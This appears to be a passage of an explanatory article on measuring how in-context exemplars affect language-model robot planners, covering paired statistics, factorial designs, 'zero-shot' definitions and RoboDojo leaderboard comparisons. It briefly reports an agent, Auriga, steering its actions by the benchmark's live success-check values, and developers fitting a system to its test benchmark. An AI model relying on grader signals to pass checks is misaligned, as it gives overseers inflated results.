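The format benefit is 15 points, the task-information benefit is 25 and the misdirection cost is 10. Comparing only matched and mismatched exemplars would show a gap of 35 points, of which 25 come from task information and 10 from misdirection. Comparing the matched exemplar with a zero-shot prompt would show a gain of 40 points, of which 15 come from learning the format.

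To find out how precise the 25 points are, researchers need the results for individual tasks. Suppose they are as follows:

| | Solved with format-only | Failed with format-only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with matched | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Failed with matched | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The planner solved 60 tasks only with the matched exemplar and 10 only without it. The other 130 tasks had the same outcome under both conditions, so the benefit is (60 - 10)/200, or 25 percentage points.

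Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the uncertainty from the difference on each question. Here a task scores 1 if only the matched exemplar solved it, -1 if only the format-only exemplar did, and 0 otherwise. The standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from one sample of tasks to another, comes from the variance of these scores:

```
variance       = (60 + 10)/200 - 0.25² = 0.2875
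standard error = √(0.2875/200)         = 0.038
95% interval   = 0.25 ± 1.96 × 0.038   = 0.25 ± 0.074
```

The task-information benefit is therefore 25 points, give or take about 7. Treating the two conditions as separate samples of 200 tasks would give a margin of about 9 points. Pairing narrows the margin because some tasks are easy or hard regardless of which exemplar the prompt contains.

McNemar's test asks whether a split as uneven as 60 to 10 could be chance. If the choice of exemplar made no difference, each of the 70 tasks with different outcomes would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The test divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

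```
z = (60 - 10)/√(60 + 10) = 5.98
```

A result above 1.96 or below -1.96 would occur about 5% of the time by chance. A result as extreme as 5.98 would occur less than once in a hundred million times.

When few outcomes change, the choice of McNemar test version matters. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios. The traditional exact test was so conservative that it often missed real differences. They recommend a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, structured demonstrations raised success on 43 tasks from 76.7% to 90.7%. Six tasks changed from failure to success and none changed the other way. The reported p-value of 0.031 matches the exact test's result (2 × 1/64). The mid-p value is half that,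 0.016.

The margin of error depends on how many tasks change outcome in each direction, not just on the success rates. In the invented example, the mismatched exemplar lowers the success rate by 10 points, or 20 tasks. If 35 tasks went from success to failure and 15 from failure to success, the interval is 10 ± 7 points and p is about 0.005. If 60 tasks went from success to failure and 40 the other way, the drop is still 10 points, but the interval is 10 ± 10 and p is about 0.05. Researchers should therefore publish the paired counts as well as the percentages.

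The same arithmetic gives the number of tasks a study needs. If the two conditions disagree on a quarter of the tasks, Miller's formula gives about 190 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and nearly 780 for a 5-point difference.

Four conditions also allow six pairwise comparisons, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. They can limit this risk by choosing the three differences in advance and correcting the p-values. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies such a correction to every pair it tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes statistical models that analyse more than two sets of results together. These models work equally well when the sets come from one planner with four prompts.

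### Which shared feature gives away the answer?

The task-information benefit doesn't show whether the model used the matched exemplar's reasoning steps, its object shapes, its number of objects or some mixture. Changing one feature at a time can miss a combined effect, because a matching number of objects may help only if the shapes match too.

A factorial design tests every combination of the three features, each of which the exemplar either shares with the test task or doesn't. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of exemplar. Suppose the test task is to put every round object in the bowl, and the scene contains two balls to move. In the exemplar, the robot can sort by shape or by weight, move balls or cubes, and move two objects or three. The planner attempts each test task once with each kind of exemplar.

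If researchers change the test task and keep the exemplar fixed, a drop in success may only mean that the new task is harder. Keeping the test tasks fixed and changing the exemplar avoids this problem. One kind of exemplar might still be clearer than another, whatever the test. Researchers can cancel this out by using all eight scenes as tests too, so that an exemplar with three cubes matches some tests and not others.

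Here are invented success rates, with 200 tasks for each kind of exemplar:

| What else the exemplar shares | Different number | Same number | Effect of sharing the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reasoning nor shape | 50% | 52% | +2 |
| Shape | 54% | 60% | +6 |
| Reasoning | 64% | 66% | +2 |
| Reasoning and shape | 70% | 88% | +18 |

A main effect is the average change from sharing one feature. For the number of objects, it is (2 + 6 + 2 + 18)/4, or 7 points. For reasoning, it is 18 points, because the average is 72% across the four kinds of example that share it and 54% across the four that don't. The same calculation gives 10 points for shape.

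The 7 points are a poor summary of what the number of objects does, because its effect ranges from 2 to 18. An interaction measures how much the effect of one feature depends on another. When the exemplar shares the shape, sharing the number adds (6 + 18)/2 = 12 points on average. When it doesn't, sharing the number adds 2. The interaction between shape and number is the difference, 10 points. (Some textbooks halve this figure.)

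A model that copies whole plans should produce interactions like this one, because a copied plan works only when everything it depends on is the same in the example and the test. But if a model reuses the reasoning, it should gain from shared reasoning whether or not the shapes and numbers match. These invented results show signs of both, since shared reasoning adds at least 14 points in every case, but the largest increase comes when all three features match.

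Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. If the episodes were independent, the margin of error here would be about 5 points for a main effect and 9 for the interaction between shape and number. It would be about 18 points for the effect of shared reasoning on that interaction, so 200 tasks per kind of exemplar are far too few to measure that effect. Testing every kind of exemplar on the same tasks usually narrows these margins somewhat.

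### Why each condition needs several exemplars

The 7-point margin in the four-condition example accounts for chance in the choice of test tasks, but not in the choice of exemplar. If every matched prompt contains the same solved task, the 25-point benefit may come from something peculiar to that exemplar, such as an unusually clear reasoning trace.

Adding test tasks doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of exemplar. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) explains that, for prompts in general, adding tasks reduces only the uncertainty due to tasks, and that reducing the uncertainty due to the prompt requires more prompts. A study with thousands of tasks and one exemplar can therefore report a very narrow interval around a misleading number.

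The choice of exemplar can greatly affect measured accuracy. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested a small video model that answered questions with one exemplar in its prompt. Across five exemplars, accuracy ranged from 53.06% to 71.20%. The best exemplar raised accuracy by 16.09 points over the zero-shot prompt, but the average gain was 5.88 points, which could be chance (p = 0.126). Some of the spread may have come from the scoring, because the language model that judged the answers also received the exemplars. By contrast, when Messing tested four wordings of a prompt on a set of multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied only from 83.9% to 85.3%. Researchers can't know in advance whether changing the prompt will have a large or small effect.

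Suppose the 200-task experiment used five pairs of exemplars, each with one matched and one format-only exemplar, and ran every task with every pair. The task-information benefits might be 10, 18, 25, 32 and 40 points. The average is still 25, but the interval now comes from five values:

```
standard deviation = 11.7
standard error     = 11.7/√5    = 5.2
95% interval       = 25 ± 2.78 × 5.2 = 25 ± 15
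```

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five values give only a rough estimate of the spread. The benefit could be from about 10 to 40 points. With ten pairs and the same spread, the margin would fall to about 8 points.

When the design is more complicated, researchers can resample by exemplar. They draw exemplars at random from the ones they used, allowing repeats, and keep all the results for each exemplar they draw. They recalculate the benefit, repeat the process a few thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the estimates as the interval. *evalci* can resample whole groups of results like this. With as few as five exemplars, though, the intervals tend to be too narrow.

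Tasks from the same family need similar treatment, because a planner tends to succeed or fail on them together. Ten families of 20 tasks each therefore provide less information than 200 unrelated tasks. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

"Matched exemplars help this planner" is a claim about exemplars in general, so results from one exemplar can't support it. A researcher who only wants to know how the planner does with one particular prompt doesn't need more exemplars. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on the wider range of questions it represents.

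### Length, order and repeated runs

A matched exemplar with a reasoning trace may be ten times as long as a format-only exemplar. The extra length alone can affect the result, as Liu and colleagues found when a long demonstration left too little room for the robot's own history. Researchers can add commands to the format-only exemplar until the lengths are similar. They should also report the lengths, as *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* recommends.

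The order of the examples in a prompt can change the answers too. Ahmad and colleagues used the same order in every condition, so order couldn't explain a difference between conditions. Repeating the comparison with several orders would also show whether the result depends on a particular order.

A model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, even with an identical prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that differences between repeated answers accounted for 10% to 34% of the variation in its results. It warns that researchers who collect only one answer per prompt can mistake this noise for an effect of the prompt.

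Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, doesn't solve the problem. Messing cites a study in which accuracy still varied between runs at temperature zero, with a standard deviation of up to nine points. Miller advises against lowering it because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more from question to question.

Running each task several times and averaging its scores reduces the variance of the result. In an example of Miller's where task difficulty is spread evenly, two runs per task cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Extra runs can cut it by at most two-thirds in that example, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks. Counting three runs of one task as three separate tasks makes the confidence interval too narrow.

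The timing of the runs can also bias a comparison. If researchers test one condition in the morning and another in the afternoon, a change in the lighting or in the company's model could look like an effect of the example. *Any2Act* (2026), a study of a robot that follows demonstrations, switched between methods every ten trials. It also recorded all the demonstrations before running any of the methods, so the researchers couldn't choose the demonstrations that worked best.

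### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

An exemplar can't raise a success rate above 100% or lower it below zero. So if a planner solves 95% of tasks with the format-only exemplar, the task-information benefit can be at most 5 points, however much the matched exemplar gives away.

In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 20 episodes of two robot tasks with and without a demonstration. On one task, placing a picture frame upright, success rose from 1 in 20 without the demonstration to 13 in 20 with it. The paper doesn't report how many episodes succeeded in both conditions, but the mid-p value is below 0.001 whatever that number is.

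On the other task, fitting a gear between two others, the model succeeded in 3 of 20 episodes both with and without the demonstration. The success rate alone therefore did not reveal that the demonstration had changed the model's behaviour. Without the demonstration, the model lifted the gear but left it outside the assembly area. With the demonstration, it brought the gear between the other two and lowered it, though usually without earning any credit.

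A comparison can also miss harm from a demonstration when the planner already fails without one. In the 340-pair RoboDojo comparison by Zhang and colleagues, for example, 15 of the 34 tasks had no successes without a demonstration, so adding one couldn't have lowered their success rates.

Researchers can avoid most of this with a pilot test. They run the tasks with the format-only exemplar, drop those that the planner nearly always solves or nearly always fails, and then do new runs of all four conditions so that lucky results in the pilot don't bias the comparison.

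### Has the model copied a plan or learned a procedure?

A large task-information benefit shows that the planner used something in the matched exemplar, but not necessarily that it copied the plan. A planner that learned a sound procedure from the exemplar and applied it correctly to new objects could gain the same 25 points. Asking for longer plans, or adding a constraint that makes the exemplar's plan fail, can help distinguish copying from learning.

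To test longer plans, the exemplar might move two objects while the tests require two, four or eight. A planner that copies the exemplar's plan unchanged will fail every test with more than two. A planner that has learned the procedure will also do worse as plans get longer, but its success rate will fall more gradually. If it handles each object correctly 95% of the time, it will solve about 90% of tasks with two objects, 81% with four and 66% with eight. The format-only condition should include the same lengths. If the planner still does better with the matched exemplar at eight objects, it has probably learned a procedure that it can repeat.

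Changing a constraint can show whether the planner is copying the exemplar. Suppose the exemplar puts two balls in a bowl, but the test bowl holds only one and the instruction is to put any others on a tray. Copying the exemplar now fails at the second ball. If the matched exemplar raises success in ordinary scenes but lowers it below the format-only rate in these, the planner is following the exemplar even when the prompt rules it out. If the exemplar raises success in both, the planner is adapting what it learned.

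*Any2Act* reports the closest real test. Its robot runs on a policy, a network trained to turn camera images directly into movements. The policy received either a correct demonstration or one that conflicted with the instruction, for instance by showing a different object or order of steps. Across six tasks, with 50 trials per task in each condition, success fell from 67.3% with the correct demonstration to 23.7% with the conflicting one. The share of trials in which the robot followed the instructed order fell from 96.3% to 43.3%.

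The robot evidently followed the demonstration even when the instruction contradicted it, but it had been trained to follow demonstrations. A language model without that training might behave differently. The 43.6-point drop also combines the effects of losing useful information and being misled, which can't be separated because the researchers didn't test these six tasks without a demonstration. On a wider set of 12 tasks, a version of the policy that used only the instruction succeeded 26.2% of the time. That is close to 23.7%, so most of the drop may have come from losing useful information, though the tasks and the trained networks were different.

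A changed-constraint test can reveal copying only if the scoring checks whether the robot followed the changed constraint. In those results, when the robot had to put an apple, a pumpkin and a gourd in a pot, 24% of trials with the conflicting demonstration succeeded, although only 14% followed the instructed order. Some trials must therefore have counted as successes despite breaking the instruction.

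### A robot policy tested with its demonstration withheld

Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-ICL*, show how to isolate the effect of a demonstration on a trained policy. Theirs can work with or without one. Learning to use demonstrations may improve a policy even when it doesn't receive one, so a comparison with a policy trained without them would mix two effects. Dai and colleagues therefore tested the same trained network with its demonstration given and withheld. They also trained another version for equally long without demonstrations:

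| Training | Demonstration in the test | Success on LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 updates without demonstrations | No | 73.2% |
| 40,000 updates without demonstrations | No | 73.5% |
| 30,000 updates without, then 10,000 mostly with | No | 74.0% |
| The same network as in the row above | Yes | 75.2% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 2.0 points. Only 1.2 of those points come from giving the policy a demonstration in the test, while 0.5 come from training with demonstrations and 0.3 from longer training. All these differences are small, and Dai and colleagues report no variance because they trained and tested each version once.

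A trained policy always produces movements in the right format, so a demonstration cannot improve its format. The test without a demonstration therefore serves as both the zero-shot and the format-only condition.

On another benchmark, where the policy receives a video of a person doing the task, they also tested a misleading demonstration by shuffling the video's frames. On tasks seen in training, the ordinary video raised success by 8 points over no video, while the shuffled one lowered it by 4. The 12-point gap between the two videos therefore combines an 8-point gain from useful information with a 4-point loss from misdirection. The shuffled video has the same length and images as the original, so length can't explain the gap. It still shows the right task, though, so it isn't a mismatched exemplar in the usual sense.

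On a real robot that assembled gears, the policy succeeded in 12 of 20 trials without a demonstration. It succeeded in 13 with a demonstration recorded at the workstation where it had trained, and in 16 with one recorded at the new workstation where the test took place. Dai and colleagues treat the rise from 12 to 13 as noise but conclude that the demonstration from the new workstation helped. The rise from 12 to 16 could be noise too. Even if four trials changed from failure to success and none changed the other way, the mid-p value would be 0.06.

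## How should a success rate be read when the examples resemble the test tasks?

Many papers report one success rate per planner without a controlled comparison of prompt examples. To interpret that number, a reader has to find out how the researchers chose the examples and what other help the planner had.

### How researchers choose exemplars

Researchers often choose examples because they resemble the test tasks. For LLM-Planner, Song and colleagues took 100 solved tasks from the 21,023 in ALFRED's training set, making sure to include all seven task types. For each test instruction, software found the nine of these tasks with the most similar instructions and put them in the prompt.

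To measure the effect, they also drew the nine examples at random from the same pool of 100. The share of plans that exactly matched the stored solution fell from 40.59% to 17.48%. Both kinds of prompt showed the same format and action names, so these can't explain the gap. If the seven task types were equally common in the pool, about a quarter of the random prompts would have had no example of the test task's type.

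A test instruction can also give away the plan. ALFRED includes step-by-step instructions that people wrote while watching an expert do each task. When Song and colleagues added these to the prompt, plan accuracy in unfamiliar rooms rose from 28.67% to 43.24%.

For LoTa-Bench, Choi and colleagues compared three ways of choosing five examples from a second household dataset. They used a mixed set with one example from each of the five task types, five examples of the test task's type, or the five whose instructions were most similar to the test task's. For every size of LLaMA 1, the most similar examples worked best and the mixed set worst. With the most similar examples, the 65-billion-parameter model completed 43.25% of subgoals. GPT-3, which is nearly three times as large, completed 40.82% with the mixed set.

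The mixed set that Choi and colleagues call "random" always includes one example of the same type as the test task, so even the lowest scores in this comparison came from prompts containing a similar task.

In EmbodiedBench, Yang and colleagues gave every model the same fixed set of examples for each environment, ten by default. That makes comparisons between models fairer, but the success rates still depend on the examples, as the drop to around 40% without them showed. The form of the examples also mattered. In a test with two examples per prompt, adding camera images to them raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on basic manipulation tasks by 16.7 points, or 8 tasks out of 48.

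Examples resemble the test most closely when they demonstrate the same task. *In-Context Learning Enables Robot Action Prediction in LLMs* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents RoboPrompt, a planner whose prompt contains ten successful episodes of the test task with the objects in other positions. RoboPrompt succeeded in 51.8% of test episodes across 16 simulated tasks, and in about 40% when the prompt contained two examples.

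Much stronger models have replaced all the ones that produced these results, so the scores are out of date. But researchers still choose examples in these ways.

### What the two sides are claiming

Developers have a good reason to use examples that resemble the task. A company that sells a kitchen robot can store solved tasks and add the closest one to the prompt for each request. A test that chooses examples the same way measures the success rate the company's customers will get.

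LLM-Planner's main result supports the claim that a hundred labelled examples are enough to build a competitive planner. Song and colleagues made a fair comparison by training two rival systems on the same 100 examples. In unfamiliar rooms, the rivals completed less than 1% of tasks, while LLM-Planner completed 16.42%.

When the examples resemble the test tasks, critics object to citing the success rate as evidence that a model can reason about physical tasks or handle new ones. Song and colleagues suggest that their work could lead to versatile agents that learn many tasks quickly, but their pool of examples covered all seven types of test task. Their success rate therefore doesn't show how the planner would do on a type that the examples didn't cover.

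In *JustRUA*, Wang and colleagues acted on a similar objection. They left demonstrations out of their final system regardless of the score, because demonstrations "draw on the tasks being scored". The score was 39.9 with a demonstration that included images and 38.0 without one.

The two sides are making different claims, which need different scores:

| Claim | Score that supports it |
|---|---|
| The robot can do a task when its prompt contains a similar one | Success with matched exemplars, chosen as they would be in use |
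| The robot can do a kind of task that its examples don't cover | Success on new task families, with mismatched or format-only exemplars |
| Written reasoning improves the plans | Success with the same exemplars, with and without their reasoning traces |
| One model plans better than another | Success of both models with the same exemplars, controller and tasks |

A developer who wants to predict how a robot will do in use needs the first two scores, because some requests won't resemble anything in its library. If a share *c* of requests has a matched exemplar, the expected success rate is:

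```
expected success = c × Sm + (1 - c) × Sx
```

The four-condition example used invented success rates of 80% with matched exemplars (Sm) and 45% with mismatched ones (Sx). At those rates, a robot whose example library covers 90% of requests would succeed 76.5% of the time, and one whose library covers half of them would succeed 62.5% of the time. On a benchmark whose examples cover every test family, the measured success rate would be 80%.

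Retrieval software returns the closest example even when nothing in the library is close to the request. Using a format-only exemplar for those requests could improve the success rate. If the exemplar gave the 55% success rate from the same invented results, then by the formula the robot with half coverage would succeed 67.5% of the time.

Success on familiar tasks may be weak evidence of how well a planner will do on other tasks. When Choi and colleagues trained a planner on ALFRED and tested it on their other household dataset, it completed 10.38% of subgoals, compared with 32.22% for the untrained planner. Only the untrained planner had examples from the second dataset in its prompt, which may explain part of the gap.

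A robot's success rate also measures planning only indirectly, because a good plan can fail when the robot carries it out. In unfamiliar rooms, LLM-Planner's initial plan was exactly right for 43.24% of tasks, but the robot completed only 14.26% of all tasks.

StellarEdge AI's *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes Auriga, a controller that connects GPT-6 Astra to a robot. In 210 RoboDojo episodes, the robot succeeded 59.2% of the time using its arms. When the model could instead move objects directly along a path it chose, success rose to 76.2%. An example in the prompt that helps the robot grasp objects could therefore raise the success rate without improving the model's decisions about which objects to move and where.

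### Three meanings of "zero-shot"

Researchers use "zero-shot" in different ways, so readers cannot tell from the label whether a planner had seen similar tasks. Zhou and colleagues apply it both to their main benchmark runs, which included demonstrations but no training on the benchmarks, and to tests of awkward movements with no demonstrations. In *RoboICL*, Liu and colleagues use it to mean that the model gets no demonstrations, though it may still have task descriptions, a record of the current episode and feedback on its actions.

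StellarEdge AI's definition is stricter and has three conditions:

1. Before the test, nobody runs trials on the target task, even in other layouts, to develop or select prompts, programs, skills or policies for that task.
2. During the test, the agent has no demonstrations or other solved examples.
3. The agent attempts each case once, without a reset or a second try, and the result counts whether it succeeds or fails.

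The agent may still correct itself within an episode, for instance by picking up an object it has dropped. The first condition also covers help other than examples, so a guide that a model writes from its own failed attempts, as in RoboARCade, would violate that condition even if the prompt contained no demonstration.

### What the RoboDojo leaderboard compares

StellarEdge AI also published a table showing what help different robot agents had. Two of its six columns show whether anyone ran trials on the test tasks before the test and whether they used repeated trials to refine the system. The other four show what the agent had during the test: code or skills for the task, notes from earlier trials, text or code derived from demonstrations, and the demonstrations themselves.

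Six of the systems in the table also have leaderboard scores. None of the six used demonstrations or anything derived from them, so the last two columns are left out here. Five are agents built on GPT-6 Astra alone, and the sixth, WorldScape-R²SI, also uses a trained robot model.

| System | Trials on test tasks | Refined over trials | Task code or skills | Notes from trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
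| Zhang and colleagues' controller | No | No | No | No | 22.48% |
| EmbodiedEvo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 38.95% |
| WorldScape-R²SI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 39.35% |
| HexaShell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 46.85% |
| PyRUA-Lean | Not reported | Not reported | No | No | 50.35% |
| Auriga | No | No | No | No | 57.74% |

HexaShell's 46.85% mostly measures how well an agent does after practising the test tasks, while Zhang and colleagues' 22.48% is for an agent that had never attempted them. The difference between the two rates therefore doesn't show which controller is better.

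Even a single system's average can combine tasks that it was prepared for differently. HexaShell had no task-specific development or notes for the eight tasks in RoboDojo's "Open" group, which make up a fifth of its average. It succeeded 55.25% of the time on these tasks and only 32.00% on the precision tasks, where it did have such help, so task difficulty evidently matters a great deal too.

More preparation doesn't go with higher success in this table, where the systems with the lowest and highest rates both have "no" in every column. The controller can make a large difference. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra's average score, which includes partial credit, from 29.7 to 50.3 by changing the controller, without adding demonstrations. Their changes included keeping more of the episode's history, stopping each movement early and adding depth estimates.

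StellarEdge AI argues that repeated trials on one scene fit a system to that layout, so it does worse when the objects move, but its own figures support this only weakly. On 12 tasks with both standard and randomised scenes, Auriga's success rate fell from 52.28% to 45.61% when the scenes were randomised. HexaShell's fell from 38.00% to 31.00%, and EmbodiedEvo's rose slightly, from 30.33% to 31.33%. HexaShell and EmbodiedEvo may also have practised in randomised scenes, which would make them look less dependent on layout than they are.

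The table also leaves out what a model learned in training. The runner-up to Auriga on the leaderboard, GO-3 Nano Preview, combines an agent with a trained robot model and succeeded 56.42% of the time. Because the two systems were prepared differently, Auriga's 1.3-point lead is weak evidence of which would do better on a new task.

### Auriga's own preparation

Auriga's row needs the same scrutiny because StellarEdge AI measured progress during development on RoboDojo, the benchmark it later used for the main test. It developed Auriga through 13 versions, using failures such as a jammed pin or a slipping cloth to decide which tools to improve. The first version succeeded in 4.0% of 50 test cases, the fifth in 36.2% across all 42 tasks, and the last in 57.7%.

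StellarEdge AI froze the final version before the evaluation and says that it contains no code or prompts for particular tasks. Read literally, the first condition rules out only trials used to develop something for a particular task, so the final version meets it. But developers who keep the changes that raise a benchmark's score can fit a general tool to that benchmark without mentioning any of its tasks. An audit that removed every task used in development would leave no RoboDojo tasks to test.

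The table is also inconsistent in how it treats tools influenced by trials on the test tasks. StellarEdge AI entered "not reported" for PyRUA-Lean because PyRUA-Lean's developers hadn't said whether such trials influenced its tools. But StellarEdge AI entered "no" for Auriga in both columns, even though such trials did influence Auriga's tools. A separate column for tools developed on the test tasks would have made the difference clear.

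Auriga's improvement may still be real, since better depth estimates and a preview of each movement should help with many tasks. StellarEdge AI also tested the frozen system on a second benchmark, RoboCasa365, in which a single arm on a mobile base does household tasks in unfamiliar kitchens. Auriga succeeded in 73.2% of 250 episodes. Two other agents that used GPT-6 Astra with a trained robot model succeeded in 59.2% and 56.4%, and the one that scored 59.2% had explored each task beforehand. This result is better evidence than the RoboDojo score that Auriga can handle tasks it wasn't developed on.

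Auriga's result on RoboCasa365 has its own weakness, because the benchmark provides the source code that checks for success and live values of the conditions that code tests. In one episode, Auriga turned a stove knob until it looked off. The flame was still burning and the "burner on" condition was still true, so the model turned the knob further. A robot in a real kitchen could check the flame but would not have the condition's value.

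The label "unseen" can also mislead in RoboCasa365, which groups its longer tasks as "seen" or "unseen" by whether similar tasks appear in the benchmark's training demonstrations. Auriga didn't train on those demonstrations, but it still succeeded in 67.5% of episodes in the seen group and 57.5% in the unseen one. With 80 episodes in each group, the gap could be chance, or the unseen tasks may be harder. A planner that had trained on the demonstrations could show the same gap for the same reasons.

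### A procedure for reading a result

Four steps are usually enough to work out what a published success rate supports:

1. Find the exemplars. They may be in an appendix or the code. Check whether the researchers fixed them, drew them at random or retrieved them for each test, and look for practice runs, notes and task-specific code.
2. Compare the exemplars with the tests. Check whether they share a task family, object shapes, the number of objects to move and the reasoning steps. Then list what is left for the planner to work out.
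3. Look for a result without that help. The best is a format-only, mismatched or zero-shot run with the same model, controller and tasks. A different system's zero-shot score is a poor substitute.
4. Restate the claim, including the help. If the restated claim is much narrower than the paper's conclusion, only the narrower one has support.

RoboPrompt is a useful case because Yin and colleagues describe their prompt clearly. They tell GPT-4 Turbo that it will receive demonstrations and must produce actions that "match the trends in the demos". Each demonstration gives the instruction, the objects' starting positions as numbers, and the gripper's pose at 5 to 15 important moments, such as when it closes. The prompt contains no written reasoning.

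The comparison in the second step shows that the tests match their demonstrations very closely. Each test comes from the same task as its demonstrations and uses the same named objects, so the shapes and number of objects match too. The sequence of poses in each demonstration shows the order of the steps and how to approach each object. Only the objects' positions and orientations change, so the model mainly has to work out how to adjust the gripper's poses to fit.

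A simple program, the template-copy baseline for coordinates, could attempt the test tasks by measuring where the gripper was relative to an object in one demonstration and applying the same offset in the test. Comparing its success rate with the language model's would show how much the model added. Model size didn't always matter much. Qwen2-7B, a small model, averaged 48.8%, close to GPT-4 Turbo's 51.8%, though Llama 3 8B averaged only 28.3%.

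For the third step, the main results include no run of the same planner without demonstrations. They include VoxPoser, a zero-shot system that succeeded 21.0% of the time, but it uses a different method and its prompts need adjusting for each task. The 31-point gap between the two systems therefore doesn't measure what the demonstrations contributed.

The test closest to a new task was on a real robot. The demonstrations showed the robot pressing one button, and the test instruction listed several buttons to press in order. RoboPrompt succeeded in 8 of 10 trials (95% confidence interval 49% to 94%). The model had to repeat a known action for each button, but the instruction gave the number and order of the presses. With a single button, RoboPrompt had succeeded in 90% of trials. If each press had the same chance of success, it would complete two presses 81% of the time and three 73% of the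 time. The result is good evidence that the model could repeat a demonstrated procedure, but weak evidence that it could devise one.

Success rates also varied widely between tasks. On the eight simulated tasks in the first half of the results table, such as closing a jar and pushing a button, success averaged 86%. On the other eight, which Yin and colleagues describe as more challenging, it averaged 17.5%. Even ten demonstrations of the right task were often not enough when the task required precise contact or several stages.

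GPT-4 Turbo completed about half of the episodes on 16 simulated tasks when it had ten demonstrations of each task with the same objects, plus the exact position of every object. That result supports the paper's title, which is about predicting actions from examples. It doesn't show how often the model could work out a manipulation task that nobody had demonstrated.

### What authors should report

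Authors can spare readers most of this detective work. They should publish the complete prompt for every test, or code that reproduces it, and explain how they chose the exemplars. They should also report:

- the number of tests with an exemplar from the same family, and how many of those share its object shapes, number of objects or reasoning steps
- separate success rates for matched and mismatched exemplars, with counts as well as percentages
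- a format-only run on the same tasks, and all four conditions if they can afford them
- the success rate of a template-copy baseline
- every task they used in development, and how many versions of the prompt or controller they tried
- the number of attempts per task, and any signal that told the planner whether it had succeeded
- what they mean by "zero-shot", if they use the term

Most of this fits in a short summary beside the main result. Here is an invented one for a planner that solved 146 of 200 tasks, or 73%:

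```
Exemplars:        1 per prompt, retrieved from 60 by instruction
Same family:      160 of 200 tests (52 also had the same number of objects)
Matched:          128/160 solved (80%)
Mismatched:       18/40 solved (45%)
Format-only:      110/200 solved (55%), same tasks and model
Template copy:    36/200 solved (18%)
Development:      12 prompt versions, tried on 30 other tasks
Attempts:         1 per task, no resets, no success signal
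```
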